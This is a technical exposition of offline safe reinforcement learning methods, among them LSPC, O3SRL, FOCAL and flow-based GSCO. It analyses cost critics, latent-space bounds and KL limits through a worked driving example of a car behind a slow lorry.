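For a policy with two parameters, let $g_r=(4,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,1)$. Their plain average, $(1.5,\,0.5)$, points partly against $g_c$, so a small step along it would raise cost. The formula gives $(1,\,1.5)$, which improves both objectives for a small enough step and doesn't require a multiplier to converge to the right value.

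The gradients and the choice between them still depend on the cost critic. If the critic estimated a true cost of 14 as 9, training would be in the middle range when it should be reducing cost alone. Guo, Zheng and colleagues therefore train several cost critics and use the mean of their estimates plus a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation. Estimates of 8, 9, 11 and 12 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so $k=2$ gives 13.2. This helps when the critics' estimates differ, but critics trained on the same records may all underestimate the same costs.

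DRCORL also adds a term that raises the estimated cost of the policy's own actions. Xu and colleagues had considered such a term for CPQ but rejected it because it also penalises familiar actions, so they used a detector for unfamiliar actions instead. The term makes DRCORL more cautious than necessary about familiar actions, but removes the need to identify unfamiliar ones.

A theorem bounds the new policy's cost by that of the behaviour policy plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ bounds the KL divergence between the two policies. For $\gamma=0.99$, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a divergence of 0.01, that term is at least 1,414, but no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100, so the bound gives no practical assurance here. Even a tighter bound of this form could not show that the new policy meets the cost limit if the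 behaviour policy already exceeds it.

### Online optimisation of the multiplier

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the Lagrangian objective and change how the multiplier moves. Their method, O3SRL, merges reward and cost into one number before any critic sees them:

$$r'=r-\lambda\,\big(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\big).$$

With $\kappa=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the allowance is 0.1 per step. At $\lambda=2$, a step with a reward of 3 is relabelled with a reward of 1.2 if its cost is 1, and 3.2 if its cost is 0. Any offline algorithm can then train on the relabelled data as if there were no safety constraint. "Online" refers to online optimisation, the theory of making repeated choices as conditions change; the method collects no new driving data.

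The general version trains a policy for the current $\lambda$ in each round, then updates $\lambda$ with a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the averages over many rounds approach a solution of the minimax problem. However, the update would need a fresh estimate of the policy's cost in every round, a weakness shared with BCQ-Lag.

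The practical version restricts $\lambda$ to a few values, five in the main experiments, and chooses among them with EXP3, a multi-armed bandit algorithm. EXP3 keeps a probability for each value and draws one, which the method uses to train the policy for ten gradient steps. EXP3 then lowers that value's probability, by more when the policy does better on the relabelled reward. If the policy exceeds the limit, a large $\lambda$ makes its relabelled reward low, so large values become more likely. If the policy is well within the limit, a large $\lambda$ adds a bonus to the relabelled reward, so small values become more likely. Two values were enough to satisfy the limit on the tasks tested, and using more than five added little reward.

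This removes the separate cost evaluation, but the bandit still needs an estimated value for the relabelled reward, and the offline algorithm's critic can underestimate the cost included in that value as easily as a cost critic can. The convergence proof applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but the practical version returns only the last one because storing them all would take too much memory. In the lorry example, the average could squeeze past on 60% of trips and meet the limit of 10, while the last policy might squeeze past on every trip, at a cost of 14.

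## How LSPC builds safety into a latent space

LSPC uses its cost critic to decide which recorded actions a generative model learns to reproduce. The policy can then choose only among that model's outputs. This way of limiting a policy comes from offline reinforcement learning methods that don't account for safety costs.

### PLAS and the latent bound

*PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) trains the policy in the latent space of a CVAE, which is first fitted to the dataset and then frozen. A separate network, the latent policy, maps each state to a latent vector $z$, and the frozen decoder turns $z$ into an action. Further training changes only the latent policy, pushing it towards decoded actions to which the reward critic assigns high values. If the decoder has learned to produce only braking, following and overtaking, the latent policy can't make the car swerve across two lanes, however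 high the critic's estimate for the swerve.

This works only for latent vectors like those the decoder received in training. The decoder's output can be unpredictable for vectors far from zero, so PLAS uses tanh to keep each coordinate of $z$ between $-2$ and 2. Within those bounds, the latent policy can select a rare recorded action directly, whereas BCQ can choose one only if its generative model samples it. PLAS also trained a physical robot to slide along the edge of a cloth by touch, using about 7,000 recorded steps and five expert episodes. The robot performed about as well as the expert, while plain imitation of the same data failed.

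Zhou and colleagues also tried letting the policy add a correction to the decoded action. On one hopping-robot dataset, where actions range from $-1$ to 1, a correction of up to 0.05 raised the score from 32.9 to 35.5, but one of up to 0.5 cut it to 2.1. They also tested bounds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 on $z$. A bound of 2 worked well on most datasets, and 0.5 worked best on two. In *Let Offline RL Flow*, Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) trained a generative model on points forming two half-moons and then scaled up its latent samples. More outputs fell outside the half-moons as the scale increased. They still call clipping "rather ad-hoc", because it also discards some recorded actions.

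*Latent-Variable Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization for Offline RL* (Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAPO, which trains the CVAE with each recorded action weighted by the exponential of its reward advantage, so that the decoder mostly produces high-reward actions. On the largest of three maze tasks, LAPO scored 200.6 and PLAS scored 45.8. LAPO also bounds its latent policy, and it performed much worse on four test tasks without the bound. Like LAPO, LSPC combines a CVAE with a latent policy, but it weights the CVAE's training by cost and uses the latent policy to maximize reward.

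### The critics

LSPC stands for latent safety-prioritised constraints. Koirala and colleagues first apply IQL twice, once to reward and once to cost, which gives action values $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ and state values $V_r$ and $V_c$. None of these critics depends on the policy, so the policy networks can train alongside them or afterwards. The cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ learns from the target $c+\gamma V_c(s')$, and $V_c$ minimises

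$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\xi-\mathbf{1}\{V_c(s)<Q_c(s,a)\}\big|\,\big(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

with an expectile coefficient $\xi$ of 0.7.

Take again the drivers behind a slow lorry, who equally often braked, followed or overtook, and suppose that the cost values of these actions are 1, 2 and 4. The loss gives a weight of 0.7 to actions that cost less than $V_c$ and 0.3 to those that cost more. Its minimum is where the two sides balance:

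$$0.7\,(V_c-1)=0.3\,(2-V_c)+0.3\,(4-V_c),\qquad V_c\approx 1.92.$$

The plain mean is 2.33, so the loss has moved $V_c$ towards the cost of braking, the safest recorded action. Swapping the weights would give 2.85, which would better fit Koirala and colleagues' stated aim of discouraging underestimates of cost.

LSPC also guards against underestimating cost by training two cost critics and using the larger of their estimates when it fits $V_c$. If the two estimates for overtaking are 3.6 and 4.4, it uses 4.4.

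The low state value carries over to earlier steps. A cost-free action that leads to this state has a target of $0.99\times 1.92=1.90$, compared with 2.31 if $V_c$ were the mean.

### The cost-weighted CVAE and LSPC-S

LSPC then trains a CVAE on the dataset and weights each recorded action by its cost advantage:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{\lambda(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid s,a)}\big[\log p(a\mid s,z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

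This is advantage-weighted regression with the CVAE's evidence lower bound in place of the log-likelihood. The experiments use $\lambda=2$, cap the weights at 200 and multiply the KL term by 0.5.

With $V_c=1.92$, braking has a weight of about 6.3, following 0.86 and overtaking 0.016. These weights are 88%, 12% and 0.2% of the total, so the CVAE trains as if nearly nine drivers in ten had braked. A policy with these proportions has an average cost value of 1.13 in this state, below $V_c$. The reversed expectile therefore does no harm here if the finished policy behaves like the decoder, but it underestimates the cost if the policy often overtakes.

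The weights depend only on differences between cost values. If the three actions had cost values of 14, 15 and 17, $V_c$ would be 14.92 and the weights would be the same as before. The decoder therefore learns the safest actions that drivers took in each state, even if all of those actions were dangerous.

On the MetaDrive driving tasks, Koirala and colleagues add an absolute test that sets the weight to zero when the cost value is above 0.02. With $\gamma=0.99$, an action fails this test if it is certain to lead to a violation with a cost of 1 within the next 389 steps. All three actions behind the lorry would fail, so the decoder would have to generalise to this state from others.

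To act, the policy draws a random latent vector $z$ and decodes it into an action. In the version called LSPC-S, which is trained without reward, Koirala and colleagues restrict every coordinate of $z$ to between $-0.25$ and 0.25. They plotted its actions for one state in a simulated-car task and one in a driving task. In both, the actions covered a smaller area within the spread produced by the full prior.

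### The reward encoder and LSPC-O

LSPC-O replaces the random draw with a choice. A second encoder, $\mu(z\mid s)$, looks at the state and proposes latent vectors that lead to high reward. The CVAE's own encoder can't do this job after training, because it needs a recorded action as input. The new encoder trains through the frozen decoder:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\;z\sim\mu(z\mid s)}\Big[e^{\zeta(Q_r(s,a)-V_r(s))}\,\log p(a\mid s,z)\Big].$$

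Gradients pass through the decoder to reach $\mu$ but leave the decoder unchanged. A tanh function keeps each coordinate of $z$ within $(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$, where the latent bound $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 on most tasks and 0.6 on all BulletSafetyGym tasks except one.

A weighted CVAE already favours some actions, but a second network can still improve the policy. Chen and colleagues tested this in LAPO by sampling from the prior instead of training a latent policy. This made little difference on two walking tasks with plenty of good data, but it produced much worse policies on two maze tasks with few good examples. LSPC relies more on its second encoder because the CVAE's weights ignore reward.

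Koirala and colleagues state the aim as finding the latent vector whose decoded action has the highest $Q_r$. PLAS does this directly by following the critic's gradient. LSPC-O instead trains an encoder to produce latent vectors from which the decoder reproduces recorded actions with high reward. This training never evaluates the reward critic on decoded actions, so the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions can't affect the encoder.

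However, this loss has no cost term, and it averages over all recorded actions, including the costly ones. In the earlier IQL example, the reward values were 2 for braking, 4 for following and 9 for overtaking, and $V_r$ was 6.2. With $\zeta=2$, as in the experiments, overtaking has a weight of 254, which the cap reduces to 200. The weights of following and braking are about 0.01 and 0.0002. The reward encoder is therefore trained almost exclusively to output a latent vector that makes the car overtake, although overtaking has only 0.2% of the weight in the CVAE's training. Whether it learns to do so depends on the decoder and on $\varepsilon$.

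The decoder also limits how well LSPC-O can perform with safe actions. Swaminathan and Hazra (2026) note in *SPAARS* that the decoder's reconstruction error caps the performance of any policy confined to a CVAE's latent space. If the best safe manoeuvre needs a steering angle of 0.12 and the decoder can only reach 0.10, no latent vector will produce it. *SPAARS* assumes the policy can later train online, so it starts the policy in the latent space and then lets it output actions directly.

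### Training without a cost limit

None of these losses includes the cost limit $\kappa$, so training gives the method no information about which limit applies. The critics estimate cost without comparing it to a limit, the CVAE compares actions in the same state, and the reward encoder uses only reward. Koirala and colleagues call the method "agnostic to cost threshold variation", and they test it against three limits per task for consistency with DSRL.

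In the lorry example, with a limit of 10 and no cost so far, a car could overtake at a future cost of 4 and still have 6 to spare, yet the decoder has learned almost nothing about overtaking. If the car had already used 9.5 of its 10 units, even braking would exceed the remaining budget, but the weights would be the same. LSPC formally starts from the soft constraint on average cost, but its CVAE learns to keep cost low at every opportunity.

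A user who can accept more cost has to raise $\varepsilon$, which gives the reward encoder more of the latent space to search. The critics and the CVAE don't depend on $\varepsilon$, so only the reward encoder needs retraining. For LSPC-S, the change affects only the random draw. But no formula converts a cost limit such as 10 or 40 into a value of $\varepsilon$. Koirala and colleagues call this a key limitation and leave the link between $\varepsilon$ and cost to future work. Their theorems don't involve $\varepsilon$.

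### What the "high-probability region" contains

Koirala and colleagues justify the bound by saying that it keeps $z$ in a "high-probability region" of the prior. They take the argument from PLAS. The decoder's overall policy is an average over the prior,

$$\pi_s(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\big[p(a\mid s,z)\big],$$

so latent vectors that are likely under the prior should, in expectation, decode to actions that are likely under the safe policy $\pi_s$. The difficulty is that "high probability" can mean high density at a point or a large share of the total probability, called mass. In LSPC's 32 latent dimensions, these are very different.

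The description is right in terms of density, because a standard normal distribution is densest at zero and the allowed latent vectors form a box around zero. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the density at the box's corners, where it is lowest, is still 37% of the maximum.

The density is high inside the box, but the box is so small that hardly any samples land in it. A single coordinate falls within 0.25 of zero with probability 0.1974, so all 32 do with probability $0.1974^{32}\approx 3\times 10^{-23}$.

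| Latent dimensions | Mass within $\varepsilon=0.25$ | Mass within $\varepsilon=0.6$ | Mass within PLAS's default bound of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 95% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 20% | 91% |
| 8 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.17% | 69% |
| 32 | $3\times10^{-23}$ | $9\times10^{-12}$ | 23% |

To contain half of the prior's mass in 32 dimensions, the bound would have to be about 2.3.

Samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution mostly lie in a thin shell far from the centre. With 32 dimensions, the shell's radius is about $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.7$, while the corners of the box are only 1.4 from the centre. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives the example of a normal distribution over images centred on plain grey, where the all-grey image has the highest density but the samples never look like it.

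The average over the prior therefore doesn't show that actions decoded from the box are safe. A decoder could produce a dangerous swerve for every $z$ in the box and change $\pi_s$ by at most $3\times10^{-23}$. Training doesn't provide direct evidence either. A million steps with batches of 1,024 give the decoder about a billion latent vectors. If they are distributed like the prior, the expected number inside the box is about $3\times10^{-14}$. Koirala and colleagues warn that decoding can go wrong far from the mean because training samples are less dense there, but in 32 dimensions nearly all of the training samples would be far from the mean.

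The decoder may still work near zero. Each coordinate is within the box in a fifth of such samples, and only the combination of 32 small values is new. Many of the coordinates may not matter at all. A driving action has two components, steering and throttle or brake, so a few latent coordinates may be enough to describe it. For the rest, the KL term pushes the encoder to return the prior, which is pure noise, and the decoder learns to ignore it. If only two coordinates affect the action, both fall within the box for 3.9% of the mass, or about 40 million of the billion training vectors.

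Sampling from the shell, which holds a large share of the prior's mass, would not guarantee sensible outputs either. Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces*, trained a variational autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions on handwritten digits. When they decoded random samples from the prior, which lie in the shell, the images were meaningless. They attribute this to the sparsity of the training codes, which cover very little of such a large space. Images contain far more information than driving actions, so the result may not carry over to driving.

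Even when the decoder is smooth near zero, restricting samples to that region can make unsafe actions more likely. Suppose one coordinate determines how the car passes an object in the road. The car steers left when the coordinate is below $-0.05$, right when it is above 0.05, and nearly straight in between. Only 4% of samples from the full prior would send the car towards the object, but 20% of samples between $-0.25$ and 0.25 would. LSPC-O can also steer towards the object, because its encoder isn't given the direction each driver took, so it can average left and right turns as a Gaussian policy does.

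Akimov and colleagues remove the mismatch between density and mass by changing the prior. They replace the CVAE with a normalising flow (an invertible network) whose latent vectors are uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1 in every dimension. The box is then the whole latent space, and the flow uses all of it in training.

### How far the bound lets the encoder go

$\varepsilon$ is better understood as a limit on how far the encoder can move the action from what the decoder produces at zero. That distance depends on how the decoder maps latent coordinates to actions. Suppose a single score $u$, which is standard normal under the prior, determines what the car does behind the lorry. The car brakes when $u$ is below 1.17, follows between 1.17 and 2.85, and overtakes above 2.85. These thresholds reproduce the CVAE's proportions of 88%, 12% and 0.2%.

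If $u$ is the first coordinate of $z$, the car can only brake, whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 or 0.6. But $u$ could also be the sum of all 32 coordinates divided by $\sqrt{32}$, which has the same distribution as the first coordinate. The reward encoder can then set every coordinate close to its maximum. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, $u$ can get close to 1.41, which is enough to follow the lorry. At $\varepsilon=0.6$, it can get close to 3.39, which is enough to overtake.

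LSPC-S would behave quite differently with the second decoder, because the random coordinates would mostly cancel out. At $\varepsilon=0.6$, the score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.34, and the car would almost always brake. A test of LSPC-S would then be a poor guide to the cost of LSPC-O at the same bound.

The example also assumes that costly actions lie far from zero in the latent space. The KL term favours this layout but does not guarantee it, because the penalty is smallest when the encoder places the most heavily weighted action near the centre of the prior. A small region near zero could still decode to overtaking, and training for reward could push the reward encoder towards it.

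### What the ablations found

Koirala and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ on the MetaDrive task with the easiest road and the least traffic. As the bound widened, LSPC-O's reward and cost both rose, and which settings were safe depended on the cost limit. $\varepsilon$ therefore worked as a control for caution in this task, although the probability argument doesn't explain why.

The LSPC experiments used $\lambda$ values of 1, 2 and 4 to vary how strongly the CVAE favours low-cost actions. They covered two tasks: CarRun, in which a simulated car drives under safety rules, and BallCircle, in which a ball moves in a circle. LSPC-S stayed safe at every setting, but higher values generally lowered its reward, most clearly in BallCircle. The encoder in LSPC-O was more sensitive to $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ increased LSPC-O's reward but also its cost, which could make the policy unsafe.

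The lorry example suggests why the two versions differ. Overtaking has 3.5% of the CVAE's weight at $\lambda=1$, 0.2% at $\lambda=2$ and 0.0006% at $\lambda=4$. A random draw near zero may hardly ever produce overtaking, even at 3.5%, so LSPC-S can look equally safe at all three settings. But the reward encoder searches for that action, and a lower $\lambda$ makes it easier to find.

Changing the expectile coefficient $\xi$ from 0.7 to 0.5, which makes $V_c$ an ordinary mean, had a similar effect. LSPC-S earned more reward and remained safe, while LSPC-O incurred higher costs. Koirala and colleagues attribute this to less conservative cost estimates. But the symmetric loss gives higher estimates, 2.33 instead of 1.92 in the lorry example, so underestimated cost can't explain the riskier policy.

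The cap on the weights is one possible explanation. Within a single state, changing $V_c$ multiplies every weight by the same factor, so their proportions change only if some weights reach the cap of 200. Suppose three equally common actions have cost values of 5, 10 and 30. With $\xi=0.5$, $V_c$ is 15, and the first two actions both reach the cap, so they have equal weight even though the second has twice the cost value. With $\xi=0.7$, $V_c$ falls to 11.5. The first action still has a weight of 200, but the second has a weight of only about 19. Keswani and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of clipping, since all actions above the cap get the same weight. The symmetric loss ($\xi=0.5$) could therefore leave more actions of moderate cost in the decoder for the reward encoder to select. It also changes the cost critic's targets, which may matter as much.

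In another experiment, Koirala and colleagues reversed the roles of reward and cost. The CVAE learned to favour high-reward actions, and the second encoder then searched the CVAE's latent space for low-cost ones. They trained this version for 300,000 steps on a task in which a simulated two-legged runner must stay below a speed limit. With a small $\varepsilon$, the encoder did little to reduce cost. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduced the cost somewhat but also lowered the reward.

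Behind the lorry, the reversed CVAE would give overtaking almost all of the weight and braking about one part in a million. Latents in a small box around zero would then decode to little except overtaking. To find a safe action, the encoder would have to search farther out, where the decoder is more likely to produce actions unlike those in the data. A narrow bound in the reversed order therefore limits how much cost the encoder can avoid, which is more dangerous than limiting how much reward it can gain, as the original order does. The original order also yields LSPC-S as a by-product, so a cautious policy is available if LSPC-O incurs too much cost.

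### Exploiting the decoder's errors

Koirala and colleagues expect LSPC-O to be as safe as LSPC-S in theory, because both use the same restricted latent space. In their ablations, however, LSPC-O often incurred disproportionately higher costs under less strict settings. They attribute such differences to the reward encoder exploiting inaccuracies in the decoder, which maps latent vectors to actions only approximately.

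Suppose the decoder wrongly produces overtaking in 1% of the box. LSPC-S, which samples the box at random, overtakes on about one visit in a hundred. LSPC-O's reward encoder, with nearly all of its training weight on overtaking, can learn to pick that 1% on every visit. If overtaking incurs 3 more units of cost than braking, the same decoder error adds about 0.03 units per visit under LSPC-S and up to 3 under LSPC-O.

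Some of the extra cost may not come from errors. In the example with the score $u$, the decoder reproduces the intended proportions exactly, and the reward encoder can still reach overtaking at $\varepsilon=0.6$. A more accurate decoder would remove the wrongly decoded 1%, but overtaking would remain reachable because the cost-weighted CVAE makes costly actions rare without removing them. The zero weights in MetaDrive come closer to removing these actions, provided that the cost critic rates them as costly.

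Koirala and colleagues recommend a smaller $\varepsilon$ where safety requirements are stricter. A smaller bound makes the encoder less likely to choose either kind of unsafe action, but it also reduces reward somewhat. The bound is the same in every state, so a value small enough to keep the car safe behind the lorry also restricts it on an empty road.

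## Latent policies that adjust caution to the state or bound their drift

A single latent bound for every state cannot adjust caution to the state. *ReFORM* (2026) compares it to the coefficient that controls how closely other offline methods follow the behaviour policy. Removing the bound causes a different problem, which *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) calls "norm explosion". A latent policy trained to increase value keeps lengthening its latent vectors until they decode to out-of-distribution actions. To prevent this, the paper trains the decoder on latent vectors from a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of latent dimensions, and keeps the latent policy on the same sphere. The policy then uses the decoder only where it has been trained. But the sphere is also the same in every state, and it does not distinguish between careful and reckless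 behaviour.

Two methods from 2026 also address safety. FOCAL (feasibility-optimized conditional actor learning), from Keswani and colleagues, narrows its latent samples in dangerous states and trains without exponential weights. The other method limits how far the finished policy diverges from a generative model trained to favour safe actions.

### How FOCAL trains its actor

FOCAL first trains its critics alone for 100,000 steps. It learns reward values with IQL and uses FISOR's hazard critic, whose estimates $Q_h$ and $V_h$ are positive when a violation looks unavoidable. It then trains a CVAE alongside these critics for another 900,000 steps. The CVAE serves as the policy, with no separate reward encoder.

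For each recorded action $a$, the CVAE's encoder proposes a latent vector and its decoder returns a reconstructed action $\hat a$. The loss depends on the hazard estimates for the recorded transition:

$$\ell(\hat a)=\begin{cases}\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a) & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)\le 0,\\ \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h\,Q_h(s,\hat a) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)>0.\end{cases}$$

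Both cases include the usual KL term, with a weight of 0.5. The reconstruction term $\|a-\hat a\|^2$ keeps the output close to what a driver did, while the critic's gradient pushes it towards more reward or less hazard. Each transition uses only one critic, so there is no weight between reward and safety to tune. The coefficients $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ are 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's output in the current batch.

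The loss leaves out two kinds of transition. If $V_h(s)>0$ but $Q_h(s,a)\le 0$, the critics contradict each other, because a state cannot be infeasible if one of its actions is safe. On AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, these contradictions made up less than 5% of each batch, and leaving them in gave similar results. If $V_h(s)\le 0$ but $Q_h(s,a)>0$, the recorded action was dangerous even though a safe one was available, so FOCAL does not imitate it.

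Suppose that drivers behind the slow lorry equally often braked, followed or overtook, with hazard values of $-1$, $-1$ and 3. FOCAL fits $V_h$ with a reversed expectile of 0.9, which gives

$$0.9\times 2\,(V_h+1)=0.1\,(3-V_h),\qquad V_h\approx -0.79.$$

The state counts as feasible, so FOCAL trains on braking and following and drops overtaking. LSPC's exponential weights would only make overtaking rare.

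The reward gradient can still produce actions that no driver took. Setting the derivative of the feasible loss to zero gives $\hat a=a+\tfrac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla Q_r(s,\hat a)$. Suppose a driver followed the lorry with a throttle setting of 0.3, the reward critic rises by 4 per unit of throttle, and $\lambda_r=0.1$. The training target is then 0.5. If the hazard value was $-1$ at the driver's setting and rises by 6 per unit of throttle, it is 0.2 at the target, which is no longer safe. Keswani and colleagues leave the hazard critic out of the feasible case because reducing hazard further could make the policy too cautious. They rely on the reconstruction term to keep the target near an action that was already safe.

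This design also exposes the actor to critic errors that LSPC's reward encoder avoids, because FOCAL follows the critics' gradient at reconstructed actions. However, FOCAL does not use exponential weights, which would magnify critic errors at recorded actions.

Keswani and colleagues tested this by replacing the critic terms with AWR. They kept the same critics, transition rules and action selection, and capped the weights as FISOR does. On AntVelocity and on DroneCircle, where a simulated drone flies in a circle, the AWR version's cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit at several points, while the original stayed below the limit throughout. The test covered only two tasks with three training runs each, but the results support the concern about exponential weights.

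### A latent scale that depends on the state

To act, FOCAL draws latent vectors from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_z(s)=\text{clip}\big(-V_h(s),\,\sigma_{\min},\,1\big),$$

where $\sigma_{\min}=0.1$. The clip function replaces values below 0.1 with 0.1 and values above 1 with 1. On an empty road with $V_h=-1$, the scale is 1. At $V_h=-0.4$ it is 0.4. In an infeasible state with $V_h=3$, the formula would give $-3$, so the scale is 0.1.

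The hazard value measures the distance to danger less closely than it may appear to. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unavoidable violation gives a value between $-1$ and $-0.1$ only if it is at least 335 steps away. DroneRun episodes last about 200 steps, yet 39% of the states FOCAL visited in DroneRun had values in that range. The lorry example suggests one reason. Braking avoids any violation, so the exact value would be $-1$, but the expectile also takes overtaking into account and gives $-0.79$. The hazard value may therefore often reflect how many of the recorded drivers behaved dangerously in a state.

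FOCAL also limits each latent coordinate to between $-0.5$ and 0.5, following LSPC's code. At a scale of 1, about 62% of coordinates would fall outside this range and are set to the nearest limit. This reduces the root-mean-square size of a coordinate to 0.43, compared with 0.33 at a scale of 0.4 and 0.10 at a scale of 0.1. The latent vectors are therefore only about four times as spread out in the safest states as in the most dangerous ones, despite the tenfold difference in scale. The longest possible vector has a length of 2.8, well inside the shell at 5.7 that contains most of the prior's mass, so the doubts about how LSPC's decoder behaves near zero apply here too.

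Keswani and colleagues compared the adaptive scale with three fixed ones on four tasks. Each cell gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Latent scale | AntVelocity | CarGoal1 | CarRun | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 1.63 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.80 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 1.36 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 1.26 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 1.43 | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 1.33 |
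| Adaptive | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.58 |

Only the adaptive scale met the cost limit on all four tasks. The clearest gain is on CarGoal1, where a simulated car has to get past hazards to reach a goal. Every fixed scale exceeded the limit on that task. On DroneRun, the difference between 0.80 and 0.58 is smaller than the adaptive version's standard deviation across training runs (0.38).

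A narrow scale was not reliably safer. On DroneRun, the fixed scale of 0.1 had the highest cost, perhaps because its 16 candidate actions are nearly identical, which leaves the next stage little to choose from. This makes the adaptive scale's success harder to explain, because it uses 0.1 in the states where a choice of actions might matter most.

### Choosing among 16 candidates

FOCAL draws 16 latent vectors at each step and decodes them into candidate actions. It discards those with $Q_h>0$ and executes the remaining candidate with the highest $Q_r$. If none remain, it executes the candidate with the lowest $Q_h$. FISOR also generates 16 candidates but always executes the one with the lowest hazard. If the candidates behind the lorry included braking, with a hazard of $-1$, and following closely, with a hazard of $-0.1$, FISOR would brake, while FOCAL would follow closely because that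 earns more reward.

Keswani and colleagues also tried 1, 4 and 64 candidates on five tasks. FOCAL met the cost limit every time, even with a single candidate, so training and the latent scale were enough to meet it on these tasks without selecting among candidates. Extra candidates mainly improved reward. On the Hopper speed-limit task, going from 1 to 16 raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered the cost from 0.40 to zero. With 64 candidates, reward was lower than with 16 on all five tasks.

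Sampling more candidates also makes a critic's mistake more likely to affect which action is chosen. Suppose the decoder produces overtaking 1% of the time and the hazard critic wrongly rates it as safe. With 16 candidates, at least one will be overtaking on 15% of visits, and FOCAL will choose it because of its high reward value. With 64 candidates, this happens on 47% of visits.

Such mistakes are common. Keswani and colleagues compared the hazard critic's ratings of executed actions with what happened later in each episode. Among steps followed by a violation, the critic had rated the action safe at 12.5% on CarCircle, 22.1% on AntCircle and 25.7% on DroneRun, though later actions may have caused some of these violations. Among steps that no violation followed, it had rated the action unsafe at 9% to 32%, depending on the task. FOCAL executes an action rated unsafe only if all 16 candidates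 fail the test, so on those steps it gave up reward to avoid a violation that did not occur.

### Normalising flows

FOCAL changes where the latent vectors lie but does not measure how far the resulting policy has moved from the data. *Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* (ICML 2026) proposes a method that measures this distance. Wang and Zhang, who later tested the method, call it GSCO. GSCO replaces the CVAE with a normalising flow, an invertible network that matches every action with exactly one latent vector.

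A common way to build a flow is to stack layers that each change only part of their input. For a driving action, one layer might leave the steering unchanged and use it with the state to compute a scale of 2 and a shift of 0.1 for the throttle. A throttle of 0.2 becomes $2\times 0.2+0.1=0.5$. Subtracting 0.1 and halving the result recovers 0.2, so the layer loses no information. The next layer can change the steering.

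Because the network is invertible, the exact probability density of any action is available, whereas a CVAE gives only a lower bound. If $f_s$ maps an action in state $s$ to its latent vector and $p$ is the prior, the change-of-variables formula, given in general form in *NFTR* (2026), is

$$\log\pi_0(a\mid s)=\log p\big(f_s(a)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_s(a)}{\partial a}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the action.

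A flow also needs as many latent dimensions as the action has. Steering and throttle would need only two, whereas LSPC uses 32, so a small box around zero would hold far more of the prior's mass than it does in LSPC.

GSCO trains in two stages. It first fits the flow to the dataset with weights based on reachability, the idea behind FISOR's hazard critic, so that the flow favours feasible behaviour. In the second stage, a separate network called the latent refiner changes the distribution of latent vectors to improve the policy, subject to a limit on how far that distribution diverges from the prior.

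### From a latent limit to a limit on actions

Let the refiner draw latent vectors from a distribution $q$ instead of the prior $p$. The flow turns $q$ into the new policy $\pi$ and $p$ into the original policy $\pi_0$. Both densities contain the same determinant for any given action, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log q(z)-\log p(z)\big]=D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

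Limiting the KL divergence between the latent distributions therefore puts exactly the same limit on the KL divergence between the policies. The latent divergence also has a closed form that is easy to compute if $q$ is normal. *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Sun, 2026) uses this closed form to keep a policy close to the behaviour policy without sending gradients back through the flow.

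Suppose the divergence limit is 0.02. If $q$ keeps the prior's spread and only its centre moves, the divergence is half the squared distance, so the centre can move by at most 0.2. In the earlier lorry example, the car's action depended on a single score, and it overtook when the score was above 2.85, about 0.2% of the time. Moving the centre by 0.2 raises this to 0.4%. No $q$ within the limit can raise it above about 1.6%. To overtake on every visit, the policy would need a divergence of about 6.2.

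LSPC's box has no comparable effect. Any policy whose latent vectors all lie inside the box at $\varepsilon=0.25$ has a latent divergence of at least 52 from the prior, because the box contains so little of the prior's mass. The box limits which latent vectors the policy can output, but the policy can still output the same one every time.

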